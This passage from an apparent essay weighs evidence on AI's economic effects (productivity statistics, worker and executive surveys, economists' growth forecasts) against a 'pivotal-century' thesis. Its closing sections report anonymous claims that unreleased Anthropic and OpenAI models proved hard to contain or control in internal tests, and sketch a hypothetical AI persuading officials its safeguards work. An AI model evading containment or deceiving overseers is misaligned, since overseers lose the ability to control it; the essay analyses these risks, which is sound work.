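Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 workers in ordinary Danish workplaces to official records and found no effect on pay or working hours two years after ChatGPT's release. Their estimates rule out effects larger than 2%. Productivity may still have risen, since someone who finishes a report early may spend the time on other useful work, but employers had not yet turned any savings into shorter hours or higher wages.

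### More code, but not as much more software

Two studies from 2026 measure programmers' output beyond individual tasks. One of them, *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, July 2026), covers 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Pull requests per developer doubled, and the share that the company later reversed did not rise. This gain is much larger than those in the earlier trials. However, developers under orders to produce more can split one change into two, and the count of reversals includes only mistakes that somebody notices and undoes.

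The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026).

Weak links could explain a gap of that size. If coding takes a share s of the work behind a release and becomes g times as fast, while everything else takes as long as before, then

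increase in the rate of releases = 1 / (1 − s + s/g)

A 180% rise in coding makes g 2.8. For releases to rise by 30%, s, coding's share of the work, would have to be about 36%, which is plausible for a job that also includes planning, testing and reviewing. With that share, releases would rise by only 56% even if coding became instantaneous. The calculation is rough because 180% is the top of the range, and a smaller increase in coding would imply a larger share. AI can also help with testing and review, which would raise the 56% limit.

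The downloads point to a different limit, which is how much time people have for new software. More software therefore does not automatically make them better off. Imas describes a similar result for books. New releases tripled between 2022 and 2025, but their average quality fell, and the top 100 in each category each month were no better than before.

### What executives report

Baslandze and colleagues asked executives how much AI had changed their firms' productivity in 2025, and the average answer was a gain of 1.8%. They also asked how AI had changed revenue and the number of employees. The gain calculated from those answers was only about 0.8% in finance and other highly skilled services, and about 0.4% in most other industries. The executives expected the calculated gains to roughly double in 2026.

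The researchers think the two sets of answers differ mainly because revenue arrives later than the improvement that causes it. That could be true, for example, of a new product not yet on sale. But executives could also be overestimating the benefits of something they have just bought, as the developers in METR's study did.

Their results are also a problem for methods like Acemoglu's, which count only cost savings. Gains were most closely associated with making better products and reaching customers, and less with cutting costs. But some of those gains will cancel out across the economy. If an AI chatbot helps one shop win customers from another, the first shop's revenue per worker rises and the second's falls.

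In the larger NBER survey, more than 80% of firms reported no effect from AI on productivity or employment over the previous three years. Executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, according to Imas's summary, while employees expected about 0.9%, according to Balsinde. The executives' forecast is about half a percentage point a year, which is also Cowen's guess and roughly the rate at which workers' reported time savings have been growing. Executives have a good record of forecasting their own sales, but that doesn't mean they can forecast the effects of a technology that most of them use for an hour or two a week.

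A study of more than 12,000 European firms between 2019 and 2024 estimated that adopting AI raised labour productivity by 4%. Firms that spent more on training gained much more, which supports the J-curve argument that hidden investment matters.

### American productivity in 2025 and 2026

Official figures show that American productivity grew more slowly in 2025 than in 2024, although commentators often describe 2025 as the year it took off. The table gives average yearly productivity growth in private business outside farming, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026).

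| Period | Labour productivity | TFP |
|---|---|---|
| 1990–2000 | 2.2% | 0.9% |
| 2000–2007 | 2.7% | 1.3% |
| 2007–2019 | 1.5% | 0.6% |
| 2019–2025 | 2.2% | 1.0% |
| 2024 | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| 2025 | 2.2% | 0.8% |

Productivity growth in 2025 was strong compared with the 2010s but ordinary compared with the past eight decades. The idea of a take-off came partly from two very strong quarters in the middle of the year and partly from a large revision to job numbers.

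Erik Brynjolfsson, one of the economists behind the J-curve, made the case in February 2026. Official statisticians had just cut their estimate of jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, while output seemed to be growing at 3.7% a year in the fourth quarter. More output from hardly any more workers means higher productivity. Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reports that Brynjolfsson put growth for 2025 at about 2.7% and thought the economy was moving from investing in AI to a "harvest phase". He also said that confirming a lasting trend would take several more periods of strong growth. (The Decoder points out that he co-founded an AI consulting firm.)

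His evidence has weakened since then. The missing 403,000 jobs were only about a quarter of 1% of American employment, so removing them could give measured productivity a one-time increase of about that size. Output growth also turned out to be much lower than it had looked. *US Labor Productivity Growth Slows to 1.8% in Q4 2025* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Bureau of Labor Statistics cut its estimate of annualized fourth-quarter productivity growth from 2.8% to 1.8% within weeks. Productivity grew by 2.5% from the end of 2024 to the end of 2025, and its average for 2025 was 2.1% higher than its average for 2024.

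Jason Furman, an economist who had doubted that AI was visible in the national data, changed his mind on the day the 2.8% estimate came out. He noted that productivity was 2.2% above the level that the Congressional Budget Office had forecast in January 2020, before the pandemic. Later revisions lower that gap only to about 1.9%. But productivity could have beaten the forecast for many reasons unrelated to AI.

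The 2026 figures have changed just as much. Quartz (2026) reported a cut to the first-quarter estimate in June, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reversed that cut in August. The revised second-quarter figure is from 24/7 Wall St.'s *U.S. Nonfarm Productivity Jumped 3.6%, Well Above Forecasts* (2026), and the third-quarter figure from Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026).

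| Quarter | First estimate of labour productivity growth, annual rate | Later estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 2.8% | 1.8%, then 1.6% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 0.8% | 0.3%, then 0.8% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 3.6% | – |

Productivity rose by 2.1% over the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. That equals the average since 1947, although the latest quarter on its own looks like another sharp acceleration.

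### What the investment boom does to the totals

Labour productivity grew 2.2% in 2025, according to official figures, which attribute 0.9 percentage points of that growth to capital, 0.8 to total factor productivity (TFP) and 0.4 to a more educated and experienced workforce. Sceptics conclude that companies are buying growth with investment. Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of a job-search site, argues that capital spending, including spending on AI, contributed more to productivity growth in 2025 than in 2024, while efficiency gains contributed less.

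This is only partly right, because capital's contribution also fell, from 1.1 points to 0.9, and so accounted for a larger share of a smaller total. The stock of capital grew by 2.7%, about as much as in each of the previous four years. A historic boom in data centres hardly shows up in that figure, which is surprising. Many data centres were still under construction, and weak investment elsewhere may have offset the finished ones. The estimate for 2025 is also preliminary and uses six broad types of asset instead of the usual 90, which could hide rapid growth in computing equipment. An upward revision to capital would lower TFP, which would support the sceptics.

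Data centre construction counts towards GDP as it happens, before anyone uses the buildings. But it takes labour, so it raises output per hour only if the work is more productive than average. Imported chips add nothing at first, because GDP excludes imports.

Other errors make AI's contribution look smaller than it is. One is the hidden investment behind the J-curve. National accounts also leave out the benefit to people who use a free chatbot at home, and they may miss the better service customers get when a shop answers their questions faster at the same prices.

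The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) uses a statistical model that divides history into periods of high and low productivity growth. Using labour productivity, the model estimated a 57% chance that the United States was in a high-growth period at the end of 2025; using total factor productivity (TFP), it estimated 21%. When the researchers ran the model on data ending in 1997, early in the internet boom, labour productivity also pointed to high growth more strongly than TFP did. They take this as grounds for "cautious optimism".

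The resemblance is weaker evidence than it sounds, because they chose to compare the present with a boom that did arrive. To judge how strong the evidence is, one would need to know how often labour productivity has grown faster than TFP without a boom following. In February, Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, wrote that AI was "everywhere except in the incoming macroeconomic data", and that it might or might not follow a J-curve.

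Labour productivity has grown about 0.7 percentage points a year faster since 2019 than it did from 2007 to 2019. As a rough estimate from workers' reports of time saved, AI would have added about 0.5 points a year recently if every hour saved had become extra output. AI could therefore explain much of the recent improvement, but not the part that came before 2023. Its true contribution may be far lower. Arnon's group at Penn Wharton put AI's contribution to TFP growth in 2025 at 0.01 points. It could also be somewhat higher, because the survey's highest answer is "more than 4" hours a week, which would miss most of the gain for the few people who use agents to do weeks of work in hours.

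### Why the gains shrink

The productivity gain falls from 26% on a task to 2.2% of all working hours mostly because people used AI in only 6.3% of their hours. This part of the drop should shrink as people use AI for more of their work. Gains are also lost when slower steps in a job hold up the rest, as when faster coding leads to a queue for review. Firms can reduce those losses by reorganising, but that takes longer.

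Saved time may also never become output. Bick and his colleagues note that workers may take it as leisure. Bove (2026) reports in *Employees using AI are working faster, but the economy isn't more efficient* that researchers studying an American technology company with 200 employees found that people used the time for other tasks and ended up working more. If the extra tasks were useful, output per person would rise, but output per hour might not. Some of the remaining gains come at other firms' expense, so they disappear when statisticians add the firms together.

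Among these explanations, dilution and review queues are temporary in the sense that someone has a reason to remove them. But more advertisements competing for the same customers will add little to national output, however good AI gets at writing them.

### What the data rule out

It is no longer plausible that people will take decades to start using AI. Sceptics can still compare AI to electricity, but only to argue that work will be reorganised slowly, as Narayanan and Kapoor do. The Swedish screening trial and several large trials with programmers and customer-service staff also make it unreasonable to claim that AI saves no time on real work.

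The data also show that a compressed transition has not begun in the wider economy. The century of progress in a decade that MacAskill and Moorhouse describe would require TFP to grow by about 13% a year, and it grew by 0.8% in 2025. They never claimed that the transition had begun, but the figures rule out the simpler argument that large gains in trials will soon produce equally large gains in GDP.

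National statistics cannot yet distinguish between the economists' forecasts. Suppose annual productivity growth typically differs from its average by one percentage point, which is if anything too low for the United States. The time it takes to be reasonably sure of a change in the average is then roughly

years needed ≈ (2 × 1 point / size of the change)²

A permanent increase of two points would be clear within about a year, but an increase of half a point would take 16 years to detect, and Acemoglu's 0.1 points would take 400 years. His forecast looks too low compared with what workers and executives report, but productivity data alone will not refute it for a long time.

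The data also don't settle why the gains are still modest. A J-curve, a shortage of capable AI and a small long-run effect would all produce roughly what has happened so far. Better evidence would come from firms that reorganised around AI several years ago. If their productivity rises far above their competitors', that would support the J-curve explanation. If it doesn't, even though they use the best models, either the models still can't do enough of the work or the remaining tasks limit the gain.

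Productivity data are least informative about AI research itself. AI came to write most of Anthropic's code while national productivity grew at about its usual rate. The leading AI companies are still such a small part of the economy that their research could speed up several times over without visibly affecting GDP.

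## What economists and forecasters expect

Productivity data up to late 2026 are consistent with several very different futures, so forecasts depend heavily on judgement. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) collected the most detailed record of these judgements for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and think tanks, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public. The survey took eight hours on average, and experts earned $100 an hour.

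### Three versions of 2030

Karger and colleagues wanted to separate beliefs about AI's capability from beliefs about its economic effects, so they described three levels of capability that AI might reach by the end of 2030. Respondents estimated the probability of each level and forecast economic growth if AI reached it.

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Does half of the freelance jobs that take an experienced person a day | Does almost all freelance jobs that take five days | Surpasses every freelance engineer |
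| Science | Writes literature reviews like a capable PhD student | Runs laboratories that rapidly improve solar cells | Finishes years of research in months or days |
| Robots | Unload dishwashers in some homes | Wash dishes as fast as people | Help in any home or factory |
| Economists' average probability | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |

In the rapid scenario, AI also surpasses all customer-service agents, paralegals and clerical workers. Respondents were told that the scenarios described what AI could do, not how widely it was used, and that regulation, social norms or practical difficulties might delay its use. But AI counted as having a capability only if it could do the work as cheaply and reliably as people. The rapid scenario therefore rules out one common explanation for slow adoption, that AI makes too many mistakes.

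Economists put 61% on moderate or rapid progress. Superforecasters were a little more doubtful, with 55%.

### Growth of 2.5%, or 3.5% if AI is very capable

The table gives each group's median forecast of average yearly growth in American GDP. The last column shows the range that the median respondent thought 80% likely to contain the result.

| Group | 2025–2029, all scenarios | 2025–2029, rapid | 2045–2049, all scenarios | 2045–2049, rapid | 80% interval for 2045–2049, rapid |
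|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0% to 7.0% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3% to 9.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0% to 7.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5% to 7.1% |

The economists' forecast of 2.5% suggests that they expect AI to have some effect. Most official and private forecasts for the late 2020s are around 2%, and the two that extend to the late 2040s are 1.3% and 1.6%. The economists also expect TFP growth to rise from about 1% a year to 1.5% by the late 2040s, an acceleration about as large as that of the late 1990s. In the rapid scenario, TFP growth reaches 2.5%, still far below the pace of a compressed transition.

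GDP also understates the change, because economists expect fewer people to work. In the rapid scenario, they expect the share of adults in the labour force to fall from about 62% to 55% by 2050, and labour productivity to grow by 4% a year in the late 2040s. Karger and colleagues attribute roughly half of the fall in participation, about 10 million jobs, to AI. These changes would be large, but they have precedents. American growth averaged about 4% from 1951 to 1973, and labour force participation was last below 60% in the 1960s.

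The forecasts for 2025–2029 provide little evidence about highly capable AI, because that period ends a year before the rapid scenario's deadline. The later forecasts are more informative, but nobody was asked about 2030 to 2044, so growth could explode in the 2030s and return to 3.5% by the late 2040s. Karger and colleagues instead assume that growth changes steadily between the two forecast periods. Under that assumption, the economy is 25% larger in 2050 in the rapid scenario than in the economists' overall forecast. The economists' written reasons suggest that few of them had in mind a boom followed by a slowdown.

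### Why the economists expect so little

Economists most often gave slow and uneven diffusion as the reason for their modest forecasts, citing the decades that electricity, cars and personal computers took to raise productivity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary by the survey team, lists their other reasons. Some economists thought that an ageing population, lower immigration, trade wars and climate change would cancel part of the gain. Others pointed to the time it takes to build power stations, data centres and robot factories. Several doubted that a rich country could sustain double-digit growth, because none ever has. Some said that social unrest, war or human extinction caused by AI could reduce growth in the rapid scenario.

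Slow diffusion is a good reason for a low forecast for the 2020s, but a weaker one for the late 2040s, when AI in the rapid scenario would have matched people on cost and reliability for at least 14 years. A lag as long as electricity's would last that long, but people have adopted AI much faster than electricity. The 3.5% forecast must therefore depend partly on lasting obstacles, such as weak links or political resistance.

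The respondents with the highest growth forecasts expected breakthroughs in science and technology to outweigh all of this. A few questioned whether American GDP would still be a meaningful measure. It is unclear, for example, whether statisticians would count economic activity in space.

### Do they disagree about AI or about economics?

By the economists' own numbers, changing one's mind about AI progress should hardly change one's growth forecast. Their median growth forecasts for the late 2040s are 2.0% in the slow scenario, 2.8% in the moderate one and 3.5% in the rapid one. Weighting these by the average odds of each scenario gives 2.6%. Raising the odds of rapid progress from 14% to 50%, and reducing the odds of the other two scenarios in proportion, raises the weighted forecast only to 3.0%.

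Karger and colleagues split the variance of the forecasts, a measure of how widely they spread, into four parts. One part reflects disagreement about the effects of rapid progress, as when two economists give it the same odds but expect it to bring growth of 3% and 6%. Another reflects disagreement about capabilities, as when they agree about the effects but put the odds of rapid progress at 10% and 40%. The other two parts reflect how unsure each person is.

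| Source of variation in growth forecasts | Economists, 2025–2029 | Economists, 2045–2049 | AI experts, 2045–2049 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% | 75.3% | 65.1% |
| Disagreement about growth within a scenario | 16.1% | 19.4% | 31.1% |
| Own uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 5.0% | 3.3% |
| Disagreement about which scenario will happen | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.4% |

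These shares mean that disagreement about AI's effects typically moves an economist's growth forecast for the late 2040s about one percentage point from the group's average, while disagreement about its capabilities moves it about a tenth of a point. Most of the spread comes from individual economists being very unsure of their own forecasts, rather than from disagreement among them.

Economists disagree more about what highly capable AI would do than about whether it will arrive by 2030, but the calculation by Karger and colleagues somewhat overstates the difference. It merges the slow and moderate scenarios, so disagreement over which of those two will happen counts as disagreement about effects. Economists disagreed widely about that, and the middle half of them gave the slow scenario probabilities ranging from 17% to 60%. A rough correction would move about one of the 19 percentage points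 from effects to capabilities. Only 7 of the 19 points come from the rapid scenario. The rest come from the merged one, where economists may disagree about immigration or tariffs as much as about AI.

In *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, the economist Tom Cunningham (2025) reviewed published forecasts and reached the opposite conclusion. He writes that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics", a claim that Karger and colleagues quote and dispute. The forecasts he collected range from 0.07 to 30 percentage points of added annual growth. The highest come from models in which AI eventually automates most or all work, while many of the lowest are based on the tasks that language models could do in 2023. Differing assumptions about AI's capabilities therefore explain much of the range.

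Both findings can be true because they concern different people. How much of the variance in a group's forecasts comes from disagreement about capabilities depends on how much growth the group expects from rapid progress. Economists on average expect it to add only about one percentage point. Among people who expected it to add ten points, the same disagreement about the odds of rapid progress would matter far more. But published forecasts also exaggerate how far apart people are. The 30% figure comes from an Epoch AI model whose lead author, Ege Erdil, has said that he does not expect such growth in the United States over the next ten years.

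Some economists now accept technologists' view of AI but reject their view of growth, which is hard to reconcile with Cunningham's conclusion. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), Moll and Imas agree that capabilities are already exploding, but they think growth above 10% is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and suggest 4% to 5% as a baseline. Dario Amodei, by contrast, has said that AI could push growth to 10% or 15%. Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) suggests that the two camps differ in their starting beliefs rather than in their beliefs about AI. The survey fits that explanation, since many economists started from the historical growth rate and adjusted it only slightly.

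### Did respondents take the rapid scenario at its word?

Some of the economists' other answers are hard to reconcile with the scenario they were asked to assume. They expect white-collar jobs to make up 20% to 21% of the labour force in 2050, about the same as today, even though AI would have outperformed every paralegal and clerical worker for two decades at no greater cost. They put unemployment at 6%. This could happen if laws required human sign-off, as they do in radiology, or if displaced office workers found new office work, but this would have to be true across most of the economy.

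After reading the written reasons, Karger and colleagues concluded that respondents had understood the scenarios in broadly the same way. The most common departure was to assume faster progress in mental work and slower progress in robotics. This matters a great deal for growth, because physical tasks are among the most likely to hold it back. For those respondents, 3.5% is partly a forecast for a world with highly capable software but mediocre robots.

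The survey's design may also have kept the forecasts close to the past. Respondents saw charts of historical data next to the questions, and Karger and colleagues acknowledge that the charts may have influenced respondents too much. The medians also don't reflect the minority who expected a break with history. In the rapid scenario, a quarter of the AI experts gave a central forecast of 10% or more for the late 2040s, while a quarter of the economists gave 4.5% or more.

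A model published by Anthropic's research institute suggests how much growth depends on adoption. In the extreme scenario of *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), American growth reaches 15% a year by 2030. AI actually does almost half of today's cognitive work in that scenario. This is less than it *could* do in the survey's rapid scenario, but the survey left respondents free to assume that firms would hardly use it. Most of the economists seem to have accepted the capability but assumed long delays in adoption. Their answers are therefore evidence of how strongly economists believe in slow diffusion, but not separate evidence that diffusion will be slow.

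### Forecasts that have already come due

Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd, who was more bullish than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
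| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |

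Todd also scored his own predictions, and in several he had greatly underestimated the pace of progress. He may be biased, since he had argued in March 2025 that human-level AI might well arrive by 2030, but the misses are too large to be explained entirely by his choice of examples. Ajeya Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that by March, her January forecasts of AI's software skills for all of 2026 already looked much too conservative.

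The economists may still be right about growth. Todd and most forecasters correctly expected that AI would not have large effects on GDP or employment by now. AI companies' revenue beat the forecasts but is still tiny compared with the economy. Forecasts of the share of work done with AI, which is closer to what economists care about, were too low by nearly a third.

Benchmarks may also exaggerate what AI can do at work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the task lengths implied by benchmarks with two AI companies' internal records. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. So a forecaster who was badly wrong about FrontierMath could be much less wrong about useful work.

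The growth forecasts will be hard to score even in 2030. Economists expect average growth of 2.5% overall and 3.3% in the rapid scenario, and an ordinary recession could easily hide a 0.8 percentage point gap over five years.

### Whose forecasts deserve weight?

On capabilities, the people who expected fast progress have earned more trust than the superforecasters. Todd's rule of thumb is that what company leaders predict for the next six months takes six to 18 months. The 39% probability that economists gave slow progress already looks too high, since AI agents now succeed on 41% of the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects with four years of the forecast period left. Economists also seem to be moving toward expecting faster progress. Another panel, which answered a shorter version of the survey in February 2026, gave rapid progress a median probability of 20%, compared with 10% in the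 main survey. It forecast growth of 2.5% for 2025–2029, the same as the main survey, and 3.0% for the late 2040s.

Nobody has a comparable record on what happens to growth once AI is that capable. Superforecasters were identified mostly by their accuracy on geopolitical questions that were settled within a year or so. Conditional forecasts are also harder to check, because they can be scored only if the condition comes true. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists conditional questions among the open problems for AI forecasters, which now match the best people on ordinary questions, and human forecasters have the same problem with conditional ones.

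Economists know most about how earlier technologies spread, which is the best reason to take their growth forecasts seriously. Their knowledge helps less if AI can do research and build its own successors, which no earlier technology could do. The survey sample is another weakness. Only about 3% of the experts whom Karger and colleagues invited completed the survey, and only two of the 69 economists came from the group of Nobel laureates and other well-known names. Weighting the answers by experience and region changed the results little, but it cannot correct for an unusual interest in AI among people willing to spend eight hours on the subject.

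The economists' uncertainty is therefore more useful than their median. Their pooled answers for the rapid scenario give a one-in-ten chance that growth in the late 2040s exceeds 8.4% a year. The United States last grew that fast during the Second World War, though 8.4% is still well short of explosive growth. The survey also stops at 2050, and Moll and Imas expressly decline to argue about 2080 or 2100, so even if these forecasters are right, growth in the second half of the century remains an open question.

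## Whether slow diffusion defeats the pivotal-century thesis or postpones it

Slow diffusion could prevent a compressed transition in the 2030s and still leave the pivotal-century thesis intact, because the thesis requires only that the transition happen by 2100. Its four premises concern arrival, speed, irreversibility and influence, and most of the objections affect only the premise about speed.

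| Objection | Premise it affects | How long the obstacle lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Firms and institutions adopt AI slowly | Speed | Years or decades |
| AI saves little on today's tasks | Speed, for AI near its present level | Until AI improves |
| AI can't yet do whole jobs | Arrival | Until AI improves |
| Some essential tasks stay with people | Speed if machines take them over eventually, arrival if they never do | Unknown |
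| Experiments, power and construction take time | Speed | Mostly years |
| Laws and organisations block AI | Speed, or arrival if a ban on building it lasts | Months to generations |

Slow diffusion makes the premise of irreversibility less certain, though it is not a direct argument against it. A lag gives people more chances to prevent a bad arrangement, but it doesn't make the arrangement any easier to undo. If an army replaced its soldiers with machines over forty years, for example, voters would have about ten elections in which to object. Once the army no longer needed soldiers, though, it would obey its owner as reliably in 2070 as in 2035.

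### Lags and permanent limits

A forty-year diffusion lag would make the pivotal-century thesis meaningfully less likely but would fall far short of refuting it. Suppose AI that can do nearly all work exists in 2030, and society takes forty years to absorb it, as factories did with electricity. The transition would then finish in 2070, with thirty years of the century left. The same lag would push the transition past 2100 only if such AI arrived after 2060. So someone who put the chance of arrival at 60% by 2060 and 75% by 2100, and then became certain of a forty-year lag, should lower the chance of a transition this century from 75% to 60%.

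A lag can also spread change out instead of postponing it. If MacAskill and Moorhouse's century of progress took forty years instead of ten, TFP would grow by 3.2% a year instead of 13%. That would still be two and a half times their baseline rate, though not a compressed transition. Or growth could stay modest for decades and then accelerate sharply, as it does in Jones and Tonetti's computer-like simulation.

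The three cases below use 2030 only as an example.

| | Short lag | Long lag | Permanent limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can do nearly all work | 2030 | 2030 | Never, for some essential tasks |
| Effects reach the whole economy | 2035 | 2070 | Only in part |
| Compressed transition | Yes, from about 2035 to 2045 | Possible from 2070, unless the change is gradual | No |
| Pivotal century | Yes, if the choices are lasting and people can influence them | Yes, on the same conditions | Depends on which tasks stay human |
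| Age of someone who was 20 in 2026 | 29 | 64 | – |

Only a permanent limit contradicts the arrival premise, and even that may not defeat the thesis. Under Jones and Tonetti's assumptions, if 5% of tasks always need a person, output rises about 3.6-fold and then grows very slowly. Whether this limit defeats the thesis depends largely on which tasks make up the 5%. If they are tasks like teaching kindergarten and rewiring old houses, AI could still run weapons laboratories and police forces. If they include commanding soldiers and authorising research, people would keep the checks that they are expected to lose under the thesis.

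A lasting ban on building such AI would also contradict the arrival premise, but it might still confirm the thesis. A ban that held past 2100 would be among the most consequential choices people had ever made, and they would have made it this century because of AI. If the ban lapsed in 2080, it would only have added to the delay.

The leading sceptics mostly predict a lag. In his slides, Narayanan predicts that AI's transformative effects will unfold "over decades". *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes his comments to mean that systems able to replace people in much of their work will develop gradually over the next few decades, and concludes that "normal" is the wrong word for such a future. *AI is not normal technology*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that even if AI's effects arrive gradually at first, this would not show that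 AI resembles earlier technologies.

Narayanan and Kapoor have a fair reply to the complaint about the word "normal". They say they are claiming only that AI reaches society through the same four stages as other powerful technologies, not sorting technologies into normal and abnormal ones. But AI could pass through all four stages by 2070 and still leave machines in charge of most of the economy.

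### What would no longer be normal

In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement with three members of the *AI 2027* team, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues 2025). They agree that AI will be a normal technology until "strong AGI" exists. By this they mean AI that can learn, adapt, work alone and coordinate at least as well as the best people, and can do virtually everything people do, only faster and more cheaply. Until then, someone whose task AI takes over can usually move to another task, and automating one part of AI research leaves another part as the bottleneck.

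They also agree that if someone develops and deploys strong AGI within the next decade, "things would not be normal at all". Such AI would be better than people at the new tasks too, so displaced workers would have no other work to move into. This agreement gives Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis a clear test that it otherwise lacks. If strong AGI were in wide use by late 2035, their view would have failed or would no longer be useful.

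Strong AGI in 2055 would not count against their view in the same way. They think their framework might still help if progress toward it were gradual, and they consider the endpoint too distant to foresee or plan for. They expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years, or until at least 2075, but that forecast is compatible with machines doing most other work by then. In the long run, they think AI could automate most cognitive tasks, with people still controlling the AI and deciding how to use it. They therefore come closer to taking no position on the pivotal-century thesis than to denying it.

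The two sides disagree about where strong AGI would come from. Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can build it in a laboratory, because it would have to learn from use in the real world, which takes time. The *AI 2027* team expects rapid acceleration once AI fully automates AI research. The team's three members gave 2030, 2033 and 2035 as their median dates for strong AGI when they signed the statement.

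Both sides thought AI might surpass experts on nearly all existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 but still be unable to book a flight reliably at the end of 2029. They also expected AI to be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. That forecast already looks doubtful for mathematics. According to the Axios report *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Anthropic mathematician has used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had gone unproven for more than 150 years. But the proof is evidence about capability, and diffusion could lag behind it as easily as behind any other advance.

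### Harm before wide use

A new technology usually has to spread before it makes a country richer, but it can do harm with far fewer users. Charles Jones argues that weak links, which slow AI's benefits, may speed up its risks. An economy has to improve nearly every link in the chain to benefit fully, while an attacker may need to break only one. His example is a criminal who uses AI with superhuman programming skills to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

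The formula that he and Tonetti use for weak links can illustrate the difference. Software is about 2% of American GDP. The table compares having unlimited software with losing 90% of it, with all other inputs unchanged.

| Elasticity of substitution | Effect on output of unlimited software | Effect of losing 90% of software |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | +0.9% | −51% |
| 0.5 | +2% | −15% |
| 0.7 | +5% | −7% |

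A sceptic who uses an elasticity of 0.3 to argue that free software would barely matter therefore has to accept that losing most software would halve output. At 0.7 the two effects are much closer in size. The losses in the table also assume an extreme case in which the damage hits the whole economy and nobody repairs it. Economists estimated these elasticities from gradual changes in ordinary times, so the estimates are a poor guide to an emergency, when people have little time to find substitutes but also work hard to restore what they lost.

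Attackers also face weak links. To start an epidemic, someone has to obtain a pathogen, grow it and release it, and AI that helps with the planning may not make the laboratory work any easier. Jones's argument is therefore strongest for attacks carried out entirely through software.

In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo argues that the date that matters is the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. He sees no reason to expect that date to coincide with the date when economic growth speeds up, because the two would result from different capabilities, after different delays.

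Cost is one reason the point of no return could come before AI transforms the economy. An AI system that costs a million dollars a day is far too expensive to replace accountants, but a political faction might pay that much for an exceptional strategist. Rival governments might also keep their best systems to themselves, so a technology able to transform the economy would hardly affect it. And a dangerous AI system might only need to persuade officials that its safeguards worked and that its critics were paranoid, rather than defeat an army.

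Kokotajlo cites European colonialism as a case in which world power shifted long before economic growth sped up. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and dominated the oceans, but world economic growth did not pick up much until around 1850. Anyone relying on faster growth to detect the shift would have noticed it about 150 years late.

The precedent shows that the order is possible, but it is weak evidence about speed, since these conquests took two centuries. Besides technology, the conquerors benefited from disease, which killed much of the population of the Americas, and from local allies, including tens of thousands who joined Cortés in Mexico. Kokotajlo calls the analogy far from perfect and allows that the point of no return could come years after growth accelerates. His argument establishes that ordinary GDP growth is poor evidence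 that nothing irreversible has happened, but not that danger will come before growth accelerates.

### AI that never leaves the laboratory

The companies that develop AI can use it long before anyone else does. In November 2026, more than two dozen people familiar with debates at Anthropic and OpenAI told Mills that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. The sources said the models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests, and that many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

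The sources are anonymous, so outsiders can't check how serious the failures were, but neither company denied the problem in its published reply. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back. Mills also attributes an attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, to unreleased models. If that is right, AI has already caused a serious incident without any diffusion.

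Employees at both companies are debating whether to keep future models for internal use. If the companies did so, statistics on diffusion would cover only older and weaker systems. Adoption would be slow, as the sceptics predict, but partly because the best AI was too dangerous to sell. Meanwhile, AI research inside the companies could speed up, within the limits set by computing power and experiments.

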